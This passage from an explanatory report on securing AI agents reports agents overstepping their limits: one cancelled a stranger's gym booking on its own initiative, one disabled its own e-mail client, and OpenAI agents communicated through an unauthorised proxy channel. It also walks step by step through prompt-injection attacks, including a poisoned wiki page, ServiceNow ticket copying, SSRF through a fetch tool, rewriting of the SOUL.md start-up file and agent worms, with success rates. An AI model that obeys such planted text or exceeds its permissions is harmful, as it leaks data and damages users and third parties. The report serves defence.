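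BeyondTrust attributes the problem partly to the fact that a role for AgentCore has to trust the service as a whole. The same role therefore works for the Code Interpreter, which executes code that a model has just written; the runtime, which runs the agent; and the gateway, which connects agents to other services. The gateway may need stored passwords, but the interpreter doesn't. A developer who reuses one role for all three gives the interpreter every permission that any of them needs.

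Unit 42 found a related fault in the role that the toolkit created for each agent, and called it "Agent God Mode". Many of the role's permissions applied to every resource of a given type instead of only the agent's own. An attacker who had taken over one agent could proceed as follows:

1. Download the container image (the packaged program and its files) of any other agent in the account.
2. Find the identifier of that agent's memory in a file inside the image.
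3. Use the identifier to read the agent's stored conversations or change them.

The same role could start any other agent and run code in any interpreter in the account. Each interpreter runs under its own role, so an agent with few rights could use the rights of an interpreter with more. A narrow data policy on the first agent would not have prevented this, because the attacker needed only permission to call something with more rights.

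Unit 42 reported the fault in November 2025. AWS replied that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* lists a default role with no access to customer buckets, databases or stored secrets, which doesn't match BeyondTrust's description. AWS may have narrowed the role, or the toolkit may have created different versions, so a company that started with the toolkit should check which role its agents have. Even the listed role can download every container image in the account.

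### One poisoned invoice under two tokens

Suppose an accountancy firm holds 500 documents for each of its 200 clients, or 100,000 in total. An agent is preparing one client's tax return. The client's folder contains a builder's invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to collect bank statements and send them to an outside address.

Suppose the firm's software requests a token that can read only the current client's folder. If the model follows the hidden text and searches for bank statements, the document store returns only that client's. If the agent instead has a token for the whole store, the same mistake returns statements from all 200 clients.

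| | Token for one client's folder | Token for the whole store |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the agent can open | 500 | 100,000 |
| Possible leak if the network is open | One client's papers | Every client's papers |
| Possible leak if the network is closed | This client's data, in the draft return | Any client's data, in the draft return |
| Same hidden text in every folder, 5% success | About 10 clients' papers | Almost certainly every client's papers |

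In the third row, the closed network keeps data from reaching the builder, but the finished return still goes to the client. If the client planted the text, a token for the whole store lets the agent copy other clients' figures into the notes of the return. A token limited to that client's folder prevents this because the agent can't read other clients' figures. If the firm keeps its internal notes in the same folder, the client can still learn what the firm has written about them.

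In the last row, the builder, or somebody posing as one, has sent the invoice to all 200 clients, and the attack works in 5% of sessions. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.05 = 10. With folder tokens, this exposes about 5,000 documents, or 5% of the store. With a token for the whole store, one success exposes the whole store, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Folder tokens limit the damage from each session, but an attack that reaches many sessions can still take a lot of data.

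A short token lifetime doesn't replace a narrow scope. A script that downloads 50 documents a second would empty a 500-document folder in ten seconds. In 30 minutes it could take 90,000 documents from a store of 100,000. Expiry mainly protects against a thief who copies the token and uses it later.

### Splitting the agent

A token limited to one folder can't help if the planted text and the data worth stealing are both in that folder, like the builder's invoice and the client's bank statements. Capability isolation addresses this by splitting the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text holds no secrets and cannot act.

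Willison proposed an early version, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them under labels, so the privileged model can write "show the employee SUMMARY-1" without reading what SUMMARY-1 contains. In the purchasing example, the hidden paragraph would reach only the quarantined model, which can't open the rival bids.

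Rahman and Kim tested a simple form of this split with Llama 3.1. A planner held the session token and chose the action without seeing the attacker's web page. A separate reader, which did not have the token, summarised the page. The table shows how often the agent leaked the token when the page presented the leak as routine data handling.

| Defence | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
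| SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the first three are too uncertain to rank, but all three are well above zero. The planner and reader also leaked nothing when the attacker asked for the token in an encoded form. The zero is largely due to the design, since the reader never had the token. The planner did have it, and Rahman and Kim mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials, although they count zero leaks in those trials.

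The split agent's reported task utility of 90% comes from ten runs on harmless pages, nine of which produced an acceptable summary. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The task was also easy to split because it took one step and the planner could choose its action without knowing what the page contained.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, takes the idea further. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, which a special interpreter runs. Every value in the program has a tag recording its source and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags before each tool call. The price in a rival's bid would have a tag limiting it to purchasing staff, so the interpreter would block an e-mail to the supplier containing that price, however the planted text had disguised the request.

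*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the results that CaMeL's developers measured on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents with tools. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded. Rahman and Kim note losses much larger than these seven percentage points on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues found that defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks.

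FIDES, another system from 2025, gives each piece of data two information-flow labels, one for trustworthiness and one for confidentiality, and anything derived from the data inherits both. A check before each action can then refuse to send confidential data to an outsider, or refuse an action that untrusted text has influenced. This is a form of the taint tracking that Rahman and Kim favour where destinations have to stay open. Its weakness is the labelling, because in the deployed version, according to Narisetty and colleagues, data that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted.

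Tags and labels don't stop every leak. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels against their own system. In one, an attacker triggers an error that reveals something about a private value, much like one of Lampson's covert channels. Separating the privileged model from the quarantined model can also fail if the privileged model reads the quarantined model's output. Anthropic warns that an agent may trust a helper's report more than a raw web page because the report comes from within the same system, although the attacker may have influenced its wording.

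### An attacker who knows the defence

Most tests of these designs use a fixed set of attacks, and such tests have overstated how well other defences work. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences that train the model or filter its input. Most had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

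In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, a defence outside the model, would work better. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values. A language model writes these rules and can widen them as the task proceeds. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at this model, planting text that described the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step. They ran each test three times with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

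| Type of task | Attack success without a defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed without a defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The completion rates in the last two columns are for tasks under the standard attack. Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the adaptive attack was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction look harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, but they say their test does not prove the approach withstands a determined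 attacker.

With Progent, the agent's task completion rate fell by 18 percentage points on average, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls. In office work, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, yet adding it halved the number of completed tasks. The agent was already poor at these tasks, so the drop might be smaller with a stronger model.

Narisetty and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses only tools and values the rules already allow, so their result doesn't measure the risk that remains after a company has limited an agent to what its task needs.

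### What the task itself needs

When the employee asks the purchasing assistant to compare the supplier's proposal with the rival bids, the narrowest useful token covers all the bids for that tender, which are the files the supplier wants. Least privilege protects the company's other tenders and its payroll, but it does not prevent this theft.

Splitting the agent can reduce this exposure if the comparison needs only a few facts. A separate reader could open each proposal with a token for that file and return a price, a delivery date and a part number in fixed fields. Ordinary software would then build the table. The hidden paragraph could change the supplier's own figures, which the supplier could have done anyway, but it would never be in the same context as another bid. If the employee asks which proposal has the most convincing plan for handling delays, the split no longer helps, because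 some model has to read all the texts together.

In other tasks, the agent's action has to depend on outside text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an e-mail and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to a calendar. A stranger's e-mail must therefore be able to cause a calendar entry. CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to confirm such steps, which brings back the problem that people approve most of what they see. A token that can add entries but can't read or delete them would at least limit an attacker to adding false meetings.

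An agent can also misuse narrow access without any attacker. CoSAI describes a case from August 2026 in which an agent running on Claude, while booking a gym class for its user, cancelled a stranger's place on its own initiative. The gym's booking interface didn't check whose reservation a request concerned. The agent stayed within its sandbox and used an interface it had permission to use. Its authority covered the type of request but not whose reservation it could change. A token naming the user would have helped only if the gym's server had compared that name with the name on the reservation.

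Such misuse is hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned tool result has steered an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An on-behalf-of token adds the user, the agent and the permitted task to the log, so an investigator can at least find every file the agent opened with that token.

### Standards for agent identity

The technical standards for narrow tokens mostly predate AI agents. OAuth 2.0, the common method for letting one program access an account without its password, can already issue short-lived tokens with limited rights. Extensions let a program exchange a broad token for a narrower one, or request permission for a specific operation, such as one payment up to a stated amount. CoSAI and NIST both want companies to extend these systems to agents instead of building separate ones. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025),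 an OpenID Foundation white paper, also starts from existing tools, then sets out an agenda for the problems that more autonomous agents will raise.

The standards can express a narrow permission, but someone still has to decide what it should cover. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask what to do when an agent combines data from several sources into a result more sensitive than any one of them. For example, a user might have the right to see each supplier's delivery record and each contract price, but not a ranking of suppliers by profit margin.

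The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) plans a project to demonstrate working methods with commercial products. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments. Anthropic, which gave Cowork's agent a separate token for each session, is also undecided on the broader question of whether an agent should have its own identity across products or act as an extension of its user. It expects a mixture of the two.

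## Attacks that stay inside the private network

Earlier sections treated theft as a problem of getting data out of the company, but an employee who wants the rival bids already works inside it. For that person, the chance q that a route out is open is close to 1 whatever the firewall does, because the route is the company's own wiki or ticket system. Other attackers want to delete records, change a payment or mislead a buyer rather than obtain data, and none of that requires an outbound connection.

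### A trap in the company wiki

Suppose a warehouse clerk at the manufacturer wants the prices in a current tender. The clerk can edit the wiki page on delivery conditions but can't open the tender folder. When a buyer uses the purchasing assistant, it can open both.

1. The clerk adds a paragraph to the wiki page telling anyone who compares bids to list the prices in the page's comments, supposedly for freight planning.
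2. A buyer asks the assistant which bids meet the company's delivery conditions.
3. The assistant opens the bids and the wiki page with the buyer's rights, so the clerk's paragraph and the prices are now in the same context.
4. If the model follows the paragraph, it posts the prices as a comment.
5. The clerk reads the comment and deletes it.

An empty allowlist, a name filter, an on-premises model and an air gap would not stop this attack. Step 4 relies on an internal drop point, which is any place the agent can write to and the attacker can read, such as a shared folder, calendar or ticket. A token without write access to the wiki would stop the attack, but the buyer may want the agent to update that page on other days.

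An air gap stops the supplier from seeing whether the paragraph worked, but the clerk can see the result, reword the paragraph and wait for the next buyer. Such retries greatly raise success rates.

### Two demonstrations with support tickets

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni carried out almost the same attack on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use to handle internal requests. He created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and put instructions in the description of a new ticket. They told any agent reading the ticket to copy the text of a restricted ticket into it, and to find another agent if it couldn't. An administrator then used an agent that categorises tickets, and a second agent, which could read and edit records, did the copying. The low-privileged user then opened their own ticket and read the restricted text.

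ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access rules also worked as designed, because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the user who wrote the text. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role. These attacks were possible because ServiceNow, by default, puts agents published to the same channel in one team and lets them find each other (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells software that monitors agents, gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

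In the other demonstration, the attacker was a customer. Willison (2025) describes how the firm General Analysis attacked a set-up built on Supabase, a hosted database service. A developer asked the programming assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor was using a database role that ignores row-level security, the rules on which rows each user may read. One ticket contained instructions to read a table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer could see them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the same scenario. The tokens do leave the company, but through the support site, which has to be open to customers. An egress rule on the developer's machine would not stop the theft, because the machine would send only its usual traffic to the database.

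### How often insider attacks succeed

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks of this kind on 12 models. Each agent worked on a task from investment banking, law or consulting, with access to 115 to 328 files, e-mail, chat and a calendar. The attacker was a colleague who could write to some shared locations. In some attacks, the goal was to send information out by e-mail or through a web address. In others, the agent only had to copy protected information into a shared folder or calendar that the attacker could open.

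Claude Opus 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 8% of 180 attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the office tasks best, with an average score of 0.877 out of 1, but carried out 33% of the attacks. So a buyer who receives a correct comparison of the bids can't assume the assistant did nothing else. The 180 attempts are variations on 15 tasks, so the rates might differ for other kinds of work.

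In a workspace with hundreds of files, an agent may never open the one with the planted text. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether the agent read the text and whether it followed the instructions in it. Their attacker often knew three or four keywords from the user's request, such as a company's name, and put them in the planted file's name. A clerk who overhears which tender the buyers are discussing knows enough to do the same.

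The most successful attacks involved scripts. They succeeded 81–84% of the time on average when the user asked the agent to run a helper script whose contents the attacker had replaced, and 73% of the time when the user asked it to run a general-purpose script the attacker had supplied. A careless analyst who ran the same script by hand would have done similar damage. The useful control is a file permission that keeps colleagues from changing scripts others rely on.

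### Agents that answer anyone on the network

The clerk may not need to plant anything. NVIDIA's red team reports that the most common weakness it found in agents was a lack of control over who could use them. Several agents had one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. If a buyer connects such an assistant to the company chat, the clerk can message it and ask for the prices, and the tender folder's log will show the buyer's name.

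The remedy is a list of people whose messages the agent will accept. NVIDIA found that agents which ignored everyone else were significantly harder to attack. Without a list, a stolen login is also more useful to an attacker. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that someone who takes over an ordinary employee's account can tell a shared agent to fetch material that the employee could not open. One weak password among the people who can message the agent could therefore expose the tenders.

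*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live laboratory study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own e-mail accounts, file storage and chat access. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or accepted a false identity. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which protected the owners' computers but not the contents of the agents' mailboxes. The study describes individual cases, including failed attempts, but gives no rates.

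Some leaks between colleagues involve no attacker. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers train most models in conversations with one user, so a model serving several people has no reliable record of who may know what. The paper cites tests in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite instructions to protect it. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for shared agents, covers only such unintended leaks. It tests one task at a time, but earlier work it discusses found that violations became more frequent as an agent with lasting memory completed more tasks. An assistant that a purchasing department shares for a year may therefore leak more than a short test suggests.

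A company can test its own shared assistant with fake secrets if it checks for leaks beyond the final answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) logs seven channels through which a group of agents can leak, including internal ones. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), researchers put private facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application, and checked whether any of the facts reached another user's memory store.

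### Requests from a trusted address

Many internal services don't ask for a password because only the company's own machines can contact them. Some accept requests only from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to contact itself. Attackers have long got around this by making a web server fetch an internal address for them, which security engineers call server-side request forgery (SSRF). The internal service answers because the request comes from a machine that is allowed to contact it.

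An agent with a fetch tool makes server-side request forgery easy, because the attacker can tell it in plain language which address to fetch. A firewall at the edge of the network does not protect the cloud metadata service or other internal targets from these requests.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket site to study this. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any address the model supplied. On the same machine was an administration service that could list users' personal details and delete accounts. It accepted requests only from that machine. In April 2026 the researchers ran five attacks against seven models, ten times each. In four of them, the attacker typed a request into the chat:

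- find out whether a program was listening on an internal port (a numbered connection point);
- read the user records;
- change or delete data and report the result;
- delete data through an address that returns an empty reply.

In the fifth attack, an indirect injection, the attacker posted a concert review claiming that the administration address was now an approved source. An innocent user then asked what people thought of the concert. The researchers ran this attack with the ordinary system prompt and with a stricter one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

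| Model | Find a port | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
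| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen and DeepSeek nearly always followed instructions from the person in the chat and never followed those in the planted review. A company that uses either model for an internal assistant would face more risk from its own staff than from a document written by an outsider.

The stricter prompt blocked every direct attack on every model, but Llama followed the planted review's instructions more often with that prompt than without it. The list of permitted addresses was only text in the model's context, and the review looked like an update to that text. If the list had been in the fetch tool's code, the tool would have checked the address against it and blocked the request, as the domain allowlist did in *Silent Egress*.

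The zeros are limited evidence, because even ten independent trials with no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26%. These trials were not independent, since all ten took place in one conversation. Opus 4.6's refusals grew shorter over time, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also deliberately left out every check on addresses, so their results don't indicate how many real products have this flaw.

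Server-side request forgery (SSRF) appears in one list of eight classic web flaws that attackers can now exploit through a language model. The flaw is usually in a badly protected component, which accepts a database query, command or web request that the model produced from an attacker's sentence. In one documented case, a shop's public chatbot gave out customers' e-mail and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the order system never checked whose order it was. That check belongs in the order system, and no network rule can replace it, because the chatbot needs access to orders to do its job.

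### Deleted records, altered payments and bad advice

Documented damage by agents comes both from planted text and from the agents' own mistakes. *CONTRA* (2026) includes a test of an agent with access to Slack, the workplace chat service, in which seven of eight attacks succeeded. In the worst, the researchers altered two of the agent's configuration files so that deleting old messages seemed to be one of its regular duties. The agent then deleted messages in bulk without asking. The altered files are planted text, but an attacker must first be able to change them. Another attack made the agent impersonate its user in a public channel on the second try, without changing any files.

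In the *Agents of Chaos* study, one agent did comparable damage to itself during a conflict over keeping something confidential. It disabled its whole e-mail client because it had no tool for deleting a single e-mail, and it didn't reliably check whether the sensitive information was gone. Shapira and colleagues call this a disproportionate response, and it was the agent's own error. The cancelled gym reservation was also an agent's own error. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that, according to that agent's log, it noticed the missing check, tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, and found that the cancellation "actually went through".

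Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an altered payment in a constructed scenario, not a real theft. A malicious web page makes the user's browser send a forged request to the service that stores an AI assistant's memories. The request saves the attacker's payment address as a verified one, and the assistant repeats it weeks later when the user asks where to send money. The manufacturer could face a similar attack if its assistant accepted planted text saying that an approved supplier had changed banks. A rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers wouldn't stop the payment if the agent supplied the account number. The number has to come from the supplier database, which the agent shouldn't be able to edit.

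An attack that makes the agent give bad advice needs even less access, because it works even if the agent has no network connection, no secrets and no permission to change anything. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) contains 20 test tasks in which hidden text in a document reverses the decision that the document records. In a successful attack, the agent reports the reversed decision to the user and doesn't mention the hidden text. A supplier might well prefer this to stealing prices, because white text claiming that its bid meets every requirement and that a rival missed the deadline could win it the contract directly.

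Planted text can also make a service useless. In a study that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, an attacker made a chatbot tell applicants there were no jobs by adding a record to a database of job advertisements.

| Case | Harm | Cause | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack agent in *CONTRA* | Messages deleted in bulk | Planted text in configuration files | Test |
| Agent in *Agents of Chaos* | E-mail client disabled | Agent's own error | Live laboratory |
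| Gym booking | Stranger's reservation cancelled | Agent's own error | Real use |
| False payment address | Money sent to the attacker | Forged request to the memory store | Constructed scenario |
| Reversed decision | Wrong advice to the user | Planted text in a document | Test tasks |
| Job chatbot | Advertisements hidden from applicants | Planted database record | Demonstration |

### Planted text in an agent's memory

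In 2026, the security firm Lasso showed that an injection can alter a file that an agent reads at every start-up. Lasso attacked NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed environment for OpenClaw (TechTalks, *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs permanently and connects to its user's chat and e-mail accounts. The start-up file, SOUL.md, contains the agent's personality and rules. The researchers gave the agent a malicious text file during an ordinary task, and the agent rewrote SOUL.md to include the attacker's instructions (TechTalks, *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*). The sandbox did not prevent this because the agent is designed to be able to edit the file.

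If an assistant reads ten poisoned outside documents each working day and obeys one in a thousand, it will obey one about every 100 working days on average. Each success affects only that day if the assistant has no memory, but if the injected text can change its memory, the first success affects every later day until somebody inspects the memory file.

NVIDIA recommends operating-system restrictions that stop programming agents from writing to configuration files. These would have protected SOUL.md, but they would also keep the agent from updating its own rules when its user asks. An organisation could let the agent write notes to a separate file and have a person approve any change to the start-up rules.

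The notes remain a problem because a planted memory doesn't have to be an instruction. A false payment address is a statement, which a filter that looks for commands isn't designed to flag. In the forged-request scenario, the model doesn't read the text until it uses it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the memory service check where each request came from, record the source of every entry, and keep user-approved entries apart from automatically saved ones.

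Where planted text is stored also determines how often it takes effect. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text that persists in a store the agent searches from text that persists without any search. A poisoned ticket in an archive takes effect only when a question brings it up, while a line in a start-up file takes effect every time the agent starts. At least 21 of the 36 studies and incidents they analysed involved four or more of their seven attack stages, which include persistence and spread to other systems.

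### Spread between agents

An agent that follows planted text and writes messages can pass the text on. Researchers showed this in 2024 with Morris II, a prompt that told an e-mail assistant to copy the prompt and private data into its replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying the prompt and carrying out its task almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell to 64%. Both models are now old, and the researchers ran the tests in a closed system.

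In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. Their worm entered an agent's start-up file, ran whenever the agent restarted, and then spread to other agents in shared chats. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and the worm survived up to five hops between agents. Its success rate was highest, at 82%, when agents recommended a malicious add-on to each other. The worm faded when agents had to repeat its text themselves, because models tend to reword what they copy.

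OpenClaw's own sandbox setting stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had it turned on. The problem here is therefore more the default settings than a missing defence. A similar attack worked on Hermes Agent, an independently written program, so the weakness isn't specific to OpenClaw's code.

Whether such text dies out depends on how many agents each infected agent can reach. If it contacts c new agents and each obeys with probability p, it infects c × p others on average, and the infection grows when

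c × p > 1.

At the 63% rate, two contacts are enough (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). At 0.1%, an agent would need to contact more than a thousand others. The first figure comes from a test built around the attack and the second from a benchmark that stronger attackers have since overtaken, so the real rate could be anywhere between the two. The number of contacts, c, is large in an office where a hundred agents share one chat channel.

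Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the parts of a worm that spreads between AI agents already exist outside the laboratory. His evidence is the package proxy that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared the proxy, and they used it as a message board to divide up work. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green calls this "the two halves of a worm": a payload that hijacks an agent, and an agent that carries the payload to the next. He writes that if e-mail, Slack or shared documents take the place of the proxy, personal agents provide the remaining parts.

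OpenAI confirms that the models communicated through unauthorised channels. But no attacker planted the first message, and the agents were working with reduced safeguards on related tasks, so they had more reason to cooperate than a buyer's AI assistant has to obey a clerk's. Green's argument about the sandboxes is stronger. Each sandbox was meant to confine one agent, but the one service they shared connected them all. Green also reports that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompts, but adds that nobody has seen one in the wild. An OpenAI team noticed an agent posting on the message board in late May, but the company acted only in early July, when the traffic crashed the proxy.

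People can also spread malicious prompts, as Anthropic's staff did when they shared their phishing prompt on Slack. The marker they added would have revealed an infection but not prevented it. Security teams routinely paste malicious text into tickets and reports, so they need to store it where no agent reads it.

The *Agents of Chaos* study found some evidence of resistance, with agents recognising a malicious broadcast as a policy violation, but it also recorded unsafe practices spreading from agent to agent. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article by an author at the security company Sophos, notes that the best-known cases of indirect injection are still research demonstrations and that no company has suffered a widely known, large-scale disaster. Worms that spread between agents are also still research demonstrations.

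### What a network boundary can supply

Internal segmentation is the only defense against these attacks that network engineers can set up on their own. It divides the private network into zones with default-deny rules between them, so the purchasing assistant can reach the tender store and the model server but not the payroll system. The Kubernetes design that blocks traffic in both directions by default works this way. Segmentation limits SSRF to services in the agent's own zone and limits how far a worm can spread. If the manufacturer divides 200 agents into 20 groups of ten, a worm can infect at most ten agents, provided the groups share no chat channel, wiki or package mirror.

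However, a firewall between zones has no effect on the ticket site's flaw, because a request to the loopback address 127.0.0.1 never leaves the machine. Either the rule has to run on the machine itself, or the agent has to run on a different machine from the administration service. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking loopback addresses, private address ranges and internal names, except where the agent needs them.

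Services can avoid trusting requests because of their network position by authenticating every caller, even one on a neighboring machine or the same one. Each service has to implement this check, and an agent with a valid login still passes it. The service then also needs to know which user the agent is working for, and on-behalf-of tokens provide that information.

Provenance labels, such as CaMeL's tags, record where each piece of text came from. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that lacked them. A Slack channel's title looked like an onboarding record for a new colleague at an outside address. The agent found no messages in the channel, took the title as a genuine record and sent the stranger an invitation to the company's workspace. The attack gives an outsider access to the workspace without stealing any files.

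A label that says only "internal" wouldn't stop the warehouse clerk. CaMeL's tags also list who may read each value, and an organisation can do the same for documents. Let R(d) be the people who may read document d. After an agent has read documents d₁ to dₙ, it should write only to places whose readers all belong to

R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ).

In the wiki attack, everyone may read the wiki page but only the purchasing department may read the bids, so the intersection is the purchasing department. The whole company could read the comment, so the software refuses to post it, however the clerk phrased the request. The same rule would have blocked the copied ServiceNow ticket. The drawback is that the assistant also couldn't post a harmless wiki comment after opening a bid.

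Human approval suits actions that cannot be undone. Teaching slides from UT Austin give sending, pushing code, deploying and deleting as examples. AppOmni recommends a supervised mode for tools that change records or send e-mail. It also warns about a ServiceNow setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does. People pay less attention as requests multiply, so an organisation can reserve approval for the few actions that need it and rely on backups for the rest. The clerk's wiki comment needs approval because the clerk will still know the prices after someone deletes it.

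| Reply | Does a network boundary supply it? | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Internal segmentation | Yes, if it also runs between internal zones | Drop points that the task needs; requests within one machine |
| Authentication on every service | No, each service has to check | Requests made with the agent's own login |
| A list of people the agent answers | No, the agent program enforces it | Planted text |
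| Provenance labels | No, the software around the model enforces them | Mislabelled data; false statements from a trusted author |
| Approval of irreversible acts | No, a person decides | Requests that the person misjudges |

None of these does much against poisoned advice, because the assistant only writes a summary and the harm happens when the buyer believes it. Labels could at least show the buyer which document each claim came from. If the claim that a rival missed the deadline comes from the supplier's own proposal, the buyer has good reason to check when the rival's bid arrived.

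## What isolation costs and which tasks can bear it

Closing an agent's outbound connections makes it less useful, because it needs those connections to look things up, fetch files and act for its user. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is a single setting that turns off or limits most of the features that contact the outside world.

### What Lockdown Mode takes away

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for enterprise, education and healthcare customers, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it suits a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and most people don't need it. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the changes, and the last column of the table gives the kind of leak each one closes.

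| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Leak it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | Data in the address of a page |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | Data in the address of an image |
| Deep research, which reads many web pages to write a report | Off | Data in the address of a page |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off | Data typed into forms or messages |
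| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Code cannot use the network, even with the user's approval | Requests from code that the model wrote |
| Downloading files to analyse | Off | Data in the address of a file |

Ordinary software applies these limits, so planted text can't talk the model out of them.

Users can still upload files, ask questions about them and generate images. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, and blocks app actions that change data if they conflict with its protections. In a company workspace, the administrator decides which apps members may use and for what. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling any action in an untrusted app, and against enabling actions whose results an attacker might see, such as posting a comment on a page that suppliers can read.

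According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful in this mode. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers outbound communication by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove without making a system much less useful. Both views are reasonable because the loss depends on the task. Someone who asks questions about uploaded files loses little, while someone who wants ChatGPT to book a flight can't use it for that at all. OpenAI's announcement doesn't estimate how many tasks fall into each group. The nearest evidence comes from research designs such as CaMeL, which completed slightly fewer benchmark tasks than an undefended agent.

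Willison also points out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined thief.

### Planted text in a locked chat

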